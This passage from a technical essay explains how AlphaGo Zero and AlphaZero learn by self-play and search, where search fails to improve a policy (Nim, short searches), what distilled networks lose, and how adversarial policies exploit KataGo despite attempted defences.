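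The better evidence for the algorithm is the comparison with the human-trained network of the same design. That network predicted professionals' moves more often than the self-taught one (54.3% against 49.0%) but played worse. Silver and colleagues also write that the human-trained network was better at predicting who won professional games, but their table shows the opposite, with an error of 0.207 for the human-trained network and 0.177 for the self-taught one. Learning from self-play had therefore produced better judgement even of human games.

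After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours, its play reflected territory, influence and which groups of stones could survive. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals play, then came to prefer previously unknown variations.

AlphaGo Zero mastered *ladders* only late in training, although they are among the first things people learn in Go. In a ladder, one player chases a stone diagonally across the board, and each move forces the reply. Whether the stone escapes can depend on another stone at the far side. AlphaGo Zero probably struggled because each layer of its network combines only neighbouring points, and its search has to follow one line for dozens of moves before the result appears. A person can see the repeating pattern and skip to the end. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer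 in Board Games*, by Ju, Wu and colleagues, reports that AlphaZero-style programs still have trouble with long sequences in Go. Adding layers that directly relate distant points raised their program's win rate on the full board from 53.6% to 60.9%.

A second run used a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. In a tournament at five seconds per move, the resulting player reached 5,185 Elo, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and 3,144 for the version that beat Fan Hui. The network without search reached 3,055.

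The strongest earlier program was AlphaGo Master, rated 4,858, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017. Master used the same training algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and kept the rollouts and hand-designed inputs. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11 in a match with two hours per player, close to the 87% that their ratings predict. Starting from human games was evidently unnecessary for reaching the top level. It is less clear whether it did lasting harm, since Master's rollouts and hand-designed inputs could also explain the gap.

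### Chess and shogi from the same algorithm

Go suits this kind of network because a pattern of stones works in much the same way anywhere on the board and a game has only two results. In chess, pawns move in one direction, a queen can cross the board in one move, and many games are drawn. With AlphaZero, presented in December 2017, Silver and colleagues tested whether the algorithm needed Go's advantages.

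AlphaZero differed little from AlphaGo Zero. The value $v$ became the expected result, with a draw counting as 0, and the program no longer used rotations and reflections of the board. The search ran 800 simulations per move in training. Almost all settings were the same for chess, shogi and Go, but each game had its own network, trained from random weights.

AlphaZero also omits the 55% test. It has one network that updates continually, and the latest version always generates the next games, so a weaker network can produce training games for a while. The test had used the win condition a second time, to check each new network. Without it, game results guide training only through $z$ and the search. Training still worked, and Silver, Hubert and colleagues found in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018) that repeated runs reached similar strength.

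The opponents in chess and shogi were the champion programs Stockfish and Elmo. Both used *alpha-beta search*, which examines an enormous number of positions and skips lines that cannot affect the choice of move, and both scored positions using features designed by people. In Go, the opponent was the three-day AlphaGo Zero, which was much weaker than the 40-day version.

| Game | Opponent | 100 games, 2017 | Final results, 2018 | Positions per second in 2017, AlphaZero and opponent |
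|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | 80,000 and 70 million |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 91.2% of games won | 40,000 and 35 million |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (3 days) | 60 wins, 40 losses | 61% of games won | not reported |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. Training was this fast because 5,000 chips generated the self-play games, producing 44 million over the full nine-hour chess run.

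The speeds in the last column show how much a good network can reduce the search needed. AlphaZero could manage with nearly 900 times fewer positions per second than Stockfish because its priors directed the search to a few promising lines. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging also helped. MCTS averages over many positions, so their errors tend to cancel, whereas alpha-beta search takes the best or worst value at each step, which lets one badly misjudged position determine the result.

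Critics of the 2017 chess match disputed its playing conditions and pointed to a possible hardware advantage for AlphaZero, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Each program had one minute per move, and Stockfish had one gigabyte of memory for storing positions. The 2018 matches addressed much of this criticism. They allowed three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on as many processor cores as in its own championship. AlphaZero also beat a newer Stockfish and a version with a strong library of openings. It beat Stockfish even when AlphaZero had only a tenth as much thinking time.

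AlphaZero was clearly ahead in the main 2018 match, with 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses. This score of 57.5% corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points, roughly half the lead implied by the 2017 match. The 2018 result is more reliable.

### Game engines since 2017

These programs are no longer the strongest. DeepMind followed them with MuZero, which learns its own model of a game instead of receiving the rules for its search. In Go, volunteers now help train KataGo, an open-source program that learns by self-play and gained a strong new network in April 2026. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reported in July that the top-ranked human, Shin Jin-seo, had beaten KataGo by two games to one. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), however, Shin started each game with a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points. He also had five hours per game, while KataGo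 had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns.

Stockfish is again the top chess engine. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports a score of 59–41 in the 2026 engine championship final. In the 2025 final, Stockfish beat Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, with 36 wins, 43 draws and 21 losses. Stockfish now depends partly on what AlphaZero-style programs learned. It still uses a fast conventional search, but a neural network scores the positions. For Stockfish 19, its developers trained that network on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network.

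## When search improves a policy and when it does not

Search added more than 2,000 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's final network, which left the network a lot to learn from search. But the algorithm does not guarantee that search will play better than the network alone. A theorem does guarantee improvement in small problems where the values are known exactly, but each of its assumptions can fail in a program that learns.

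### The policy improvement theorem

A procedure $I$ is a policy improvement operator if, for every policy $\pi$ and every state $s$,

$$V^{I(\pi)}(s) \ge V^{\pi}(s)$$

The new policy must be at least as good as $\pi$ from every position, a stronger requirement than winning more games from the opening position. The definition also allows $I$ to return $\pi$ unchanged, so a useful operator must do strictly better from at least one position unless $\pi$ is already optimal.

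The theorem reduces this demand to a test that looks one move ahead. Take a single decision-maker in a finite problem where every attempt ends within $T$ steps and the reward arrives at the end. (In a game, an opponent with a fixed policy counts as part of the problem.) Let $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the average final reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Suppose that in every state a new policy $\pi'$ satisfies

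$$\sum_a \pi'(a|s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a) \ge V^{\pi}(s)$$

If using $\pi'$ for one move and then returning to $\pi$ is never worse than using $\pi$ throughout, the theorem implies that using $\pi'$ for every move is never worse either.

To prove it, switch policies one move at a time. Let $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ be the states that $\pi'$ passes through. The test at $s_0$ means that $V^{\pi}(s_0)$ is at most the average of $V^{\pi}(s_1)$. The test at $s_1$ means that this is at most the average of $V^{\pi}(s_2)$, and so on to the end:

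$$V^{\pi}(s_0) \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[V^{\pi}(s_1)] \le \dots \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[V^{\pi}(s_T)] = V^{\pi'}(s_0)$$

The last step holds because the value of a finished attempt is simply its reward, whatever the policy.

The *greedy* policy, which always takes the action with the highest $Q^{\pi}$, passes the test. If it gains nothing over $\pi$ in any state, the values of $\pi$ already agree with the backward calculation for perfect play, so $\pi$ is optimal.

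Self-play complicates this because the opponent also changes, so a policy that does better against the old opponent may do worse against the new one. In a finite game without repeated positions, exact greedy steps for both players still lead to perfect play. After one round, both players choose correctly in positions where every move ends the game. After two rounds, they also do so where at most two moves remain. Each further round extends this by one move, so perfect play takes at most as many rounds as there are moves in the longest game.

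A learning program has only estimates of $Q^{\pi}$. If each estimate can be wrong by up to $\epsilon$, the action that looks best can be worse than the best one by $2\epsilon$, and over $T$ moves this can add up to $2\epsilon T$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 50$, the worst case is a full point, the difference between a draw and a loss. Errors often cancel in practice, but choosing the highest estimate favours actions whose values are overestimated. Search also gives no estimate for actions it never tried. And the program can't change its policy one state at a time, because training the network on some positions also changes its choices in others.

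### What the visit counts optimise

AlphaZero doesn't train its network on the greedy choice. It trains on the search's visit counts, which come from a handcrafted selection rule. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that these counts approximate the solution of a well-defined problem. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the network's policy, $q(a)$ the search's estimate of an action's value, and $y$ any candidate policy. The visit shares track the $y$ that maximises

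$$\sum_a y(a)\,q(a) \;-\; \lambda_N \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{y(a)}$$

The first sum is the expected value of $y$. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises departures from the network. It is zero if the two policies agree, and it grows without limit as $y$ abandons an action that the network sometimes plays. The weight of the penalty is

$$\lambda_N = c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N}$$

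for $N$ simulations, $|A|$ legal actions and exploration constant $c$. In a long search it shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a short search stays near the network's policy and a long one relies on its own values.

The solution has a simple form:

$$\bar\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda_N\,\pi_\theta(a)}{\alpha - q(a)}$$

where $\alpha$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) offers an intuitive reading, which is that this policy makes the selection scores of all actions equal. The scores tend to level out during a search, because each visit lowers the exploration bonus of the leading action.

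In the previous section's ten-simulation example, the three moves had priors of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and values of −0.2, 0.5 and 0. The formula gives them shares of 0.222, 0.735 and 0.043, close to the actual visit shares of 0.2, 0.8 and 0. After 1,600 simulations with the same values, it would give the best move a share of about 0.97.

If the values $q$ are correct, this exact solution satisfies the theorem's condition. The network's own policy is one of the candidates and has zero penalty, so the chosen policy must have at least as high an expected value. Visit counts only approximate the solution. If the solution does not change during the search, the probability they give any action differs from the exact one by at most $(|A|-1)/(|A|+N)$. For the 362 moves of Go, this bound is 0.96 after 16 simulations, which guarantees almost nothing, and 0.18 after 1,600.

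Grill and colleagues give several reasons why short searches work less well. Visit shares are coarse because they are ratios of small whole numbers. A good move discovered late needs many more visits before its share reflects its value, and a move with no visits gets no credit. When the researchers used the exact solution in place of the visit counts, their program outperformed the original on Atari games and simulated control tasks and was much less sensitive to the number of simulations.

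### A search that makes the policy worse

*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka et al., 2022) shows how a short search can make a policy worse. In its example, a network assigns three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their true values are 0, 0 and 1. Sampling a move from these probabilities has an expected value of 0.2. A search limited to two simulations examines the two most probable moves, correctly finds that both are worth 0, and plays one of them, which lowers the expected value to 0.

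AlphaZero's selection rule fails in the same way here if unvisited moves count as 0. Its first two simulations go to the first two moves, so the training target becomes 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the network learns not to play the third move, which is the only good one. With this rule, the fourth simulation would have found that move. The random noise that AlphaZero adds to the priors might also bring it into the search, but noise does not guarantee improvement, since it can just as well make an optimal policy worse.

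The repair that Danihelka and colleagues propose relies on a known trick for random sampling. For each move $a$, the program draws a random number $g(a)$ from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and adds it to the network's raw score for the move. The move with the highest total is then an exact random sample from the network's policy. The program takes the $n$ moves with the highest totals, uses its simulations to find their values, and plays the one with the highest

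$$g(a) + \text{score}(a) + \sigma(q(a))$$

where $\sigma$ is any increasing function.

This can't be worse than the network on average. Without the last term, the program would play an ordinary sample from the network's policy. Adding the term can only change the choice to a move with a higher $q$, because a move with a lower score can only become the highest-scoring one if its $\sigma(q)$ is larger. In the example, the third move is among the two sampled moves about 49% of the time. If $\sigma$ gives enough weight to the values, the program plays that move whenever it is sampled, so its play is worth 0.49 on average, compared with 0.2 for the network.

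Danihelka and colleagues also changed the training target, so that a move the search never tried is given the average value of moves under the network's policy. They tested the method with MuZero, AlphaZero's successor. On a 9 by 9 Go board, ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the modified version learned reliably with two. On the full board with 400 simulations, the modified version did no worse than the ordinary one, which suggests that AlphaZero avoided the problem by using 800 simulations per move. The proof applies only when the moves are valued correctly, and a better way of sampling moves doesn't correct errors in the value network.

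### Fixed points

Training stops making progress at a *fixed point*, a policy that another round of search and training leaves unchanged. Under the theorem's assumptions, if greedy improvement can't make a policy better, that policy is optimal. In a real program, the loop can also stop at many policies that aren't optimal.

Grill and colleagues' formula can be used to find some of the fixed points, where the search returns the network's own policy. There, $\bar\pi(a) = \pi_\theta(a)$, so $\alpha - q(a) = \lambda_N$ for every move with a probability above zero. This means that all the moves the network still plays have the same estimated value, but a move with zero probability can have any value. A network that is certain of one bad move is therefore at a fixed point, and near-certainty can have the same effect in a search of limited length.

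The condition also concerns estimated values, which may be equal but wrong, and training enforces it only in positions that the program meets. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) distinguish two kinds of mastery by the positions they cover. A *champion*, the kind of player that self-play trains, gets the best possible result from the starting position, perhaps by steering every game into familiar positions. An *expert* finds the best move in any position that legal play can reach.

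Leela Chess Zero shows that search can miss a winning move even when the network ranks it highly. In one position from a game between Leela and Stockfish, White could force checkmate in five moves. Leela's network ranked the right first move second, with a probability of 16.5%, yet the search had not found the mate after examining more than a million positions. Zhou and Riis note that conventional alpha-beta search usually finds such a mate almost at once. The network's preference for another move was not extreme, so the estimated values further down the tree probably also misled the search.

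### Nim: a simple rule that self-play misses

Zhou and Riis chose Nim because anyone can check its best moves. Players take turns removing counters from heaps. On each turn, a player takes as many as they like from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find the winner, write the heap sizes in binary and note whether each column contains an odd or even number of 1s. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

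| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Odd (1) or even (0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row is the *nim-sum*. If it is all zeros, the player to move loses against perfect play, and otherwise that player can win. Here the winning move takes two counters from the heap of 3, leaving 1, 4 and 5, so every column is even. Any reply changes one heap, which makes at least one column odd, and the first player can always make all the columns even again. The empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so the first player eventually takes the last counter.

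Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on boards of five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap board had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, the six-heap board added a heap of 11, and the seven-heap board added another of 13.

| Heaps | Positions | Moves at the start | Simulations per move | Value network's accuracy at telling wins from losses | Network's probability for a winning first move |
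|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 25 | 50 | 90% | 97.9% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 36 | 60 | above 60% | 92.8% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 49 | 100 | about 50% | no clear preference |

On seven heaps, the policy network picked winning moves hardly more often than random choice would. The program's Elo rating measured its strength only against its own earlier versions, so the rating still rose for about 420 rounds of training before levelling off.

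Longer searches after training didn't always help. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the last heap, but the network assigned a probability of 97.4% to taking eight. The value network correctly evaluated taking eight as a losing move, yet the winning move received only one of 65,536 simulations. That simulation must have returned a low value, since a high one would have made the search visit the move more often. After more than four million simulations, the winning move still had only about nine visits. In a six-heap position where the network assigned a lower probability to its wrong move, the winning move received 99.1% of the visits.

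From the seven-heap starting position, four million simulations failed to pick out any of the three winning moves. That is more than six simulations for every position in the game. (Zhou and Riis list one of the three as taking seven counters from the heap of 9. The nim-sum is 15, so the right number is three.)

The search could not improve the policy because its simulations end with the value network's estimate. If that estimate is close to zero everywhere, all moves look alike, the visits roughly follow the priors, and the training target repeats what the network already plays. In Go, a value network that is only slightly better than chance still gives the search a useful signal to average. Misplacing one stone usually changes a position's value only a little, and seeing most of the board is enough for a fair guess at the winner. In Nim, partial knowledge of the position can be useless.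 If ten heaps each hold one counter or none, the player to move wins when the number of counters is odd, so someone who sees only nine heaps can do no better than chance at guessing the winner.

Search finds the right moves near the end of the game, where it reaches finished games. The network then has to generalise from these positions to larger ones earlier in the game, but positions that look almost the same have opposite results. Weak play also produces game results that label positions wrongly. In earlier experiments, Zhou and Riis had found that with a modest rate of wrong labels, a network could only guess whether a moderately long string held an odd number of 1s.

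Two control experiments support their diagnosis. In the five-heap game, they replaced the networks with tables that stored each position separately, and the policy's accuracy roughly doubled, to about 80%. They also trained the original networks on a variant in which each player owns certain heaps and may take counters only from those. In this variant, the best move is always to take one counter, and the program learned this within ten rounds. The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a game with the same best move in every position is easier in every respect.

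The seven-heap program used only 100 simulations for 49 moves and a small recurrent network, and Zhou and Riis did not try the Gumbel method. Their results show that this kind of training can fail on a tiny game with a simple solution, but not that every version must fail. The journal *Machine Learning* published the work in 2026, according to Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows*.

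### What the loop needs

A loop of this kind keeps improving only if the extra computation reliably finds something the fast policy lacks and the fast policy can learn it. The three-move example fails the first condition because the search never tries the good move. (Christiano calls a comparable barrier in amplification an *obstruction*.) Seven-heap Nim may fail both conditions, and self-play alone can't distinguish the two failures, because a poor fast policy also makes the search poor.

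A follow-up paper, *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024), isolates the second requirement by training networks on labels that no search could improve. Riis gave the networks a million examples from Nim with 20 heaps, each labelled with all the winning moves. A network that received only the current position chose a winning move about 8% of the time, even after 200 passes through the data.

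A network with almost the same design learned the task nearly perfectly once it also received the previous position, in which the nim-sum was always zero. The new nim-sum then depends only on the heap that changed, so the network never has to combine all the heaps. For example, if the heaps are 3, 5 and 6 and the opponent reduces the 5 to 4, the new nim-sum is 1, because 5 and 4 (101 and 100 in binary) differ only in the last digit. This second network still got stuck for a while at about 54% accuracy, with almost all its errors in the lowest binary digit. It reached 98.9% after 67 passes and more than 99.99% by the end.

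This was a single training run, and Riis doesn't claim that self-play would discover the same strategy. Riis also proves that shallow networks of a restricted kind can't find the winning moves on Nim boards of every size. Ordinary networks aren't restricted in this way, so the proof doesn't explain why the first network failed. The experiment shows that the obstacle can be the apprentice's input, in which case a stronger expert wouldn't help.

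## What distillation keeps and what it loses

In Go, unlike in Nim, the apprentice learned a great deal from its expert, but it remained weaker. AlphaGo Zero's raw network, playing without search, was rated 3,055 Elo, compared with 5,185 for the full program.

### The gap in AlphaGo Zero

For a difference of 2,130 points, the Elo formula gives the raw network an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{2130/400}} \approx \frac{1}{211{,}000}$$

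or about one win in 211,000 games. Nobody has played enough games to check this. The figure depends on results against programs of intermediate strength and on the assumption that the formula still holds for such unequal players.

Yet the raw network came only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. The formula gives it a score of about 37% against that program, which spread its search over 176 graphics processors. One evaluation per move had come close to replacing a large search built around weaker networks. Much of what search discovers therefore does end up in the network, even though a new search around that network still finds far better moves. (These ratings have some connection to human play. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation, because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high.)

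The 2,130-point gap overstates the loss from copying, because the network learned to copy a shorter search than the one used in the tournament. Training used 1,600 simulations per move, while the tournament allowed five seconds per move, enough for about 20,000. Some of the gap comes from imperfect copying and some from the longer search, and the tournament results don't show how much comes from each.

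### Paying in training or during play

A better network needs less search to reach a given strength. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off by training about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on Hex boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points.

On the 9 by 9 board, Jones varied the search during play from 1 to 512 positions per move. Training with ten times as much computation allowed the program to use about fifteen times less computation during play and still play equally well. The saving ends when the search is down to one position per move.

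The exchange is worthwhile only if the program will play enough moves. Suppose training takes $T$ units of computation and each move takes $m$. Ten times the training adds $9T$ and saves $\frac{14}{15}m$ on every move, so it reduces total computation after about $9.6\,T/m$ moves. If the original training took as much computation as a million moves, the break-even point is 9.6 million moves. Jones's explanation for the difference is that a search during play only has to improve one decision, while training has to improve decisions across all the positions the program may meet.

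These results come from a small game, and Jones's best networks matched perfect play on every board, which left little for search to add. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros later found that strength grows with training computation in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago, but those games are also far smaller than Go. Applying the factor of fifteen to other tasks would require a new measurement.

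### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network can play chess without searching during play. Their expert, the chess engine Stockfish 16, stayed fixed, so this was distillation without the rest of the expert iteration loop. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, at 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion labels and took the equivalent of 24 years of continuous calculation. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to predict the labels. To play, the program scores each legal move with the network and chooses the one with the highest score.

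The largest network, with 270 million parameters, earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on Lichess. Against other programs there, it reached only 2,299, while Stockfish with the time limit used for labelling reached 2,713. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the network's rating is lower against programs because humans often resign lost positions while programs play on, the two groups rarely play each other, and programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely.

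Comparing the network with its teacher, Stockfish, is more informative because both played in the same tournament. Stockfish led by 412 Elo points, so the network would score about 8.5% against it. On 10,000 chess puzzles, the network solved 95.4% and Stockfish 99.8%. The network's result is impressive for a program without search, but it failed 23 times as often as Stockfish. Increasing the network from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and doubling it again added 40. Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether even larger networks would close the gap.

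Some information disappeared before training began. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate, but the researchers recorded all of these positions as a 100% chance of winning. Mate in three and mate in five therefore have identical labels. Because the program also had no memory of its earlier choices, it could switch from one winning plan to another and fail to finish the game. To fix this, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move when the network scored the five best moves above 99%, so the program's play included a little search.

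Their tournament also included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, with and without search:

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The value network can play alone by trying each legal move and choosing the one that leads to the best-scoring position. In both programs, this one-move search beat the policy network, even though the policy network had learned from searches of hundreds of simulations. The value estimates evidently contained useful knowledge that the policy didn't use. The gaps here are smaller than in AlphaGo Zero, but this doesn't show that chess is easier to distil, because the searches were much shorter and chess has many draws.

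Later networks have improved on the 2024 transformer. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes Leela networks designed to play well rather than to copy a search, and Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that Leela networks of similar size outperform their transformer with less computation. But the top engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela in April 2026. Those ratings come from a different list, so they can't be compared with the 2024 transformer's 2,895.

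### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that plays well without search may have learned many rules of thumb, and it may also have learned to do some look-ahead within a single evaluation. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports signs of look-ahead in a Leela policy network that had learned from the searches of an earlier Leela model.

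In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A network that looks ahead should use information about h4 when it chooses the knight move. Leela's network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test this by replacing a single square's numbers, partway through the calculation, with those from a slightly altered position.

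Interfering with the square of the player's next move, h4 in this example, reduced the network's support for the correct first move enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers then excluded three squares: that square, the first move's destination, and the square they had altered. The most influential of the remaining 61 squares had an average effect that would lower 50% only to about 37%.

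They also found a part of the network that often passes information from the destination of the player's second move back to the destination of the first. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting just one number in this part to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, had an effect large enough to lower a 50% probability of the correct move to 18% or less. A simple predictor trained to read the destination of the second move from the network's internal numbers was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

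This is good evidence that look-ahead occurs, but not that it explains most of Leela's moves. Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't, and they followed only one line of play in each. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer lines. The network contained information about moves up to seven ahead, counting both players' moves, though the signal for the seventh was weak. Disturbing the squares in one promising line often made the network choose another, which suggests that it considers alternatives. The results varied greatly by type of position.

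A network can also find the right move internally and then play a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines which move the same Leela network would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. It collects 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move appeared at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. About 87% involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Jenner's tests still detected look-ahead in these positions. Reducing the weight that the network gave to the opponent's threats let it solve 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change corrected 519 wrong answers but made 129 correct ones wrong.

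To find out whether Leela's training search also missed the correct moves, Sandmann and colleagues ran it on the same positions. It gave an average of 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, so the network clearly lacks something it would have learned from search. The researchers think that such positions probably never occurred in training, and that the network carried over a preference for safe play, sensible in most games, to positions where it was wrong. Enough search during play recovers the correct move.

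Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe a similar case in a newer Leela network. White could give checkmate in one move, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. Removing a white pawn that had no part in the checkmate raised the probability of the winning move to 91.7%. The researchers trace the error to the network's overestimate of White's defensive needs. This is a single position, but a one-move search would have found the win.

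### Errors that search shares

Search can repair those chess mistakes because it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly. If the network evaluates those positions incorrectly too, more search may only reinforce the mistake. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) found such a weakness in KataGo by training opponents solely to beat it.

Their adversary learned by a version of AlphaZero's method, but it played its training games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, and it could query this network but not inspect the weights. Because a beginner would learn little from losing every game to a superhuman opponent, the researchers started with an early version of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

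The first adversary exploited a detail of the scoring rules by tricking KataGo into passing too early. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule that prevented such passes, which stopped this attack completely, and trained a second adversary. This one lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured it. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

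| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the second adversary | Number of games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

The researchers estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best humans. Ten million visits would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two percentages have standard errors of 5 to 6 points, so the size of the decline is uncertain, but search clearly didn't remove the weakness.

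KataGo typically estimated its winning chance at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. Its search averages evaluations from the same network, so it could fail to detect the danger until the capture was close. Copying the search more accurately would not help much here, because a network that perfectly imitated a 4,096-visit search would still lose nearly every game.

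Amateurs beat the adversary at Go, yet its 97.3% score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of more than 600 Elo points, which would make it far stronger than any human. The rating fails because Elo assumes that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A is stronger than C. Jones gives rock-paper-scissors as a game in which such ratings are uninformative. They are usually informative in Go, but a high average score against opponents from self-play doesn't show that a program is reliable in positions those opponents never create.

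People can exploit the weakness too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on the KGS server. The researcher also won after giving the program a nine-stone handicap. Other players have used the method against several other strong Go programs. The adversary, which was trained only against KataGo, won just 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

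### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo had been public since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. Training KataGo against the attack stopped the original adversary, but not one that was trained further. From December 2022, KataGo's developers began 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network, even though the network used only 32 visits per move. After more training against patched networks, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits per move.

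In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this patch and two other defences by training new attackers against each. KataGo's developers had continued to add hand-made positions to its training, so the researchers attacked its networks from December 2023 and May 2024. For the second defence, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the defensive half of each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself.

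The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's network combines information from neighbouring points, layer by layer, and its developer had suggested that this might prevent it from judging large rings correctly. To test this, Tseng and colleagues used self-play to train a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. With 32,768 visits, the program played at about the level of top human professionals.

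| Defence | Attacker trained afterwards | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
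| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The attack without a ring made KataGo give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where the rule against repetition then stopped it from recapturing. Training this attacker took 6% as much computation as training KataGo, and training the separate ring attacker took less than 5% as much as training the program it beat.

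The transformer's losses show that the usual network design is not the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play itself is a likely cause, because a learner has little reason to explore unfamiliar positions when its opponent has the same habits. Their experiment does not establish this, since all their programs learned from self-play, and a much deeper transformer might do better.

The defences had some success. Each version of KataGo in the nine-round series learned to beat the attacker it had trained against, usually using a small fraction of the computation that had gone into the attack. Over the whole series, attacks took 18 times as much computation as defences. Search also became more useful, as the fall in the separate attacker's win rate from 81% to 4% shows. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually make a Go program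 secure.

But the patches did not generalise as a person's understanding would. Each one so far has stopped the known attack, but new attacks have then succeeded. Most of these still used a ring, changing its size or the stones inside it in ways that make little difference to a human defender. A novice can learn to avoid all of them from a short explanation, but KataGo had to be trained on each variation. The weakness may be rare in ordinary games, but that offers little protection against an opponent who looks for it.

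## How Christiano's amplification relates to AlphaGo Zero

Before DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, Christiano had proposed a similar training loop for tasks that people can't judge unaided. In his version, a person supervises a system with help from copies of it, and the system then learns to reproduce what they achieve together.

### The order of events

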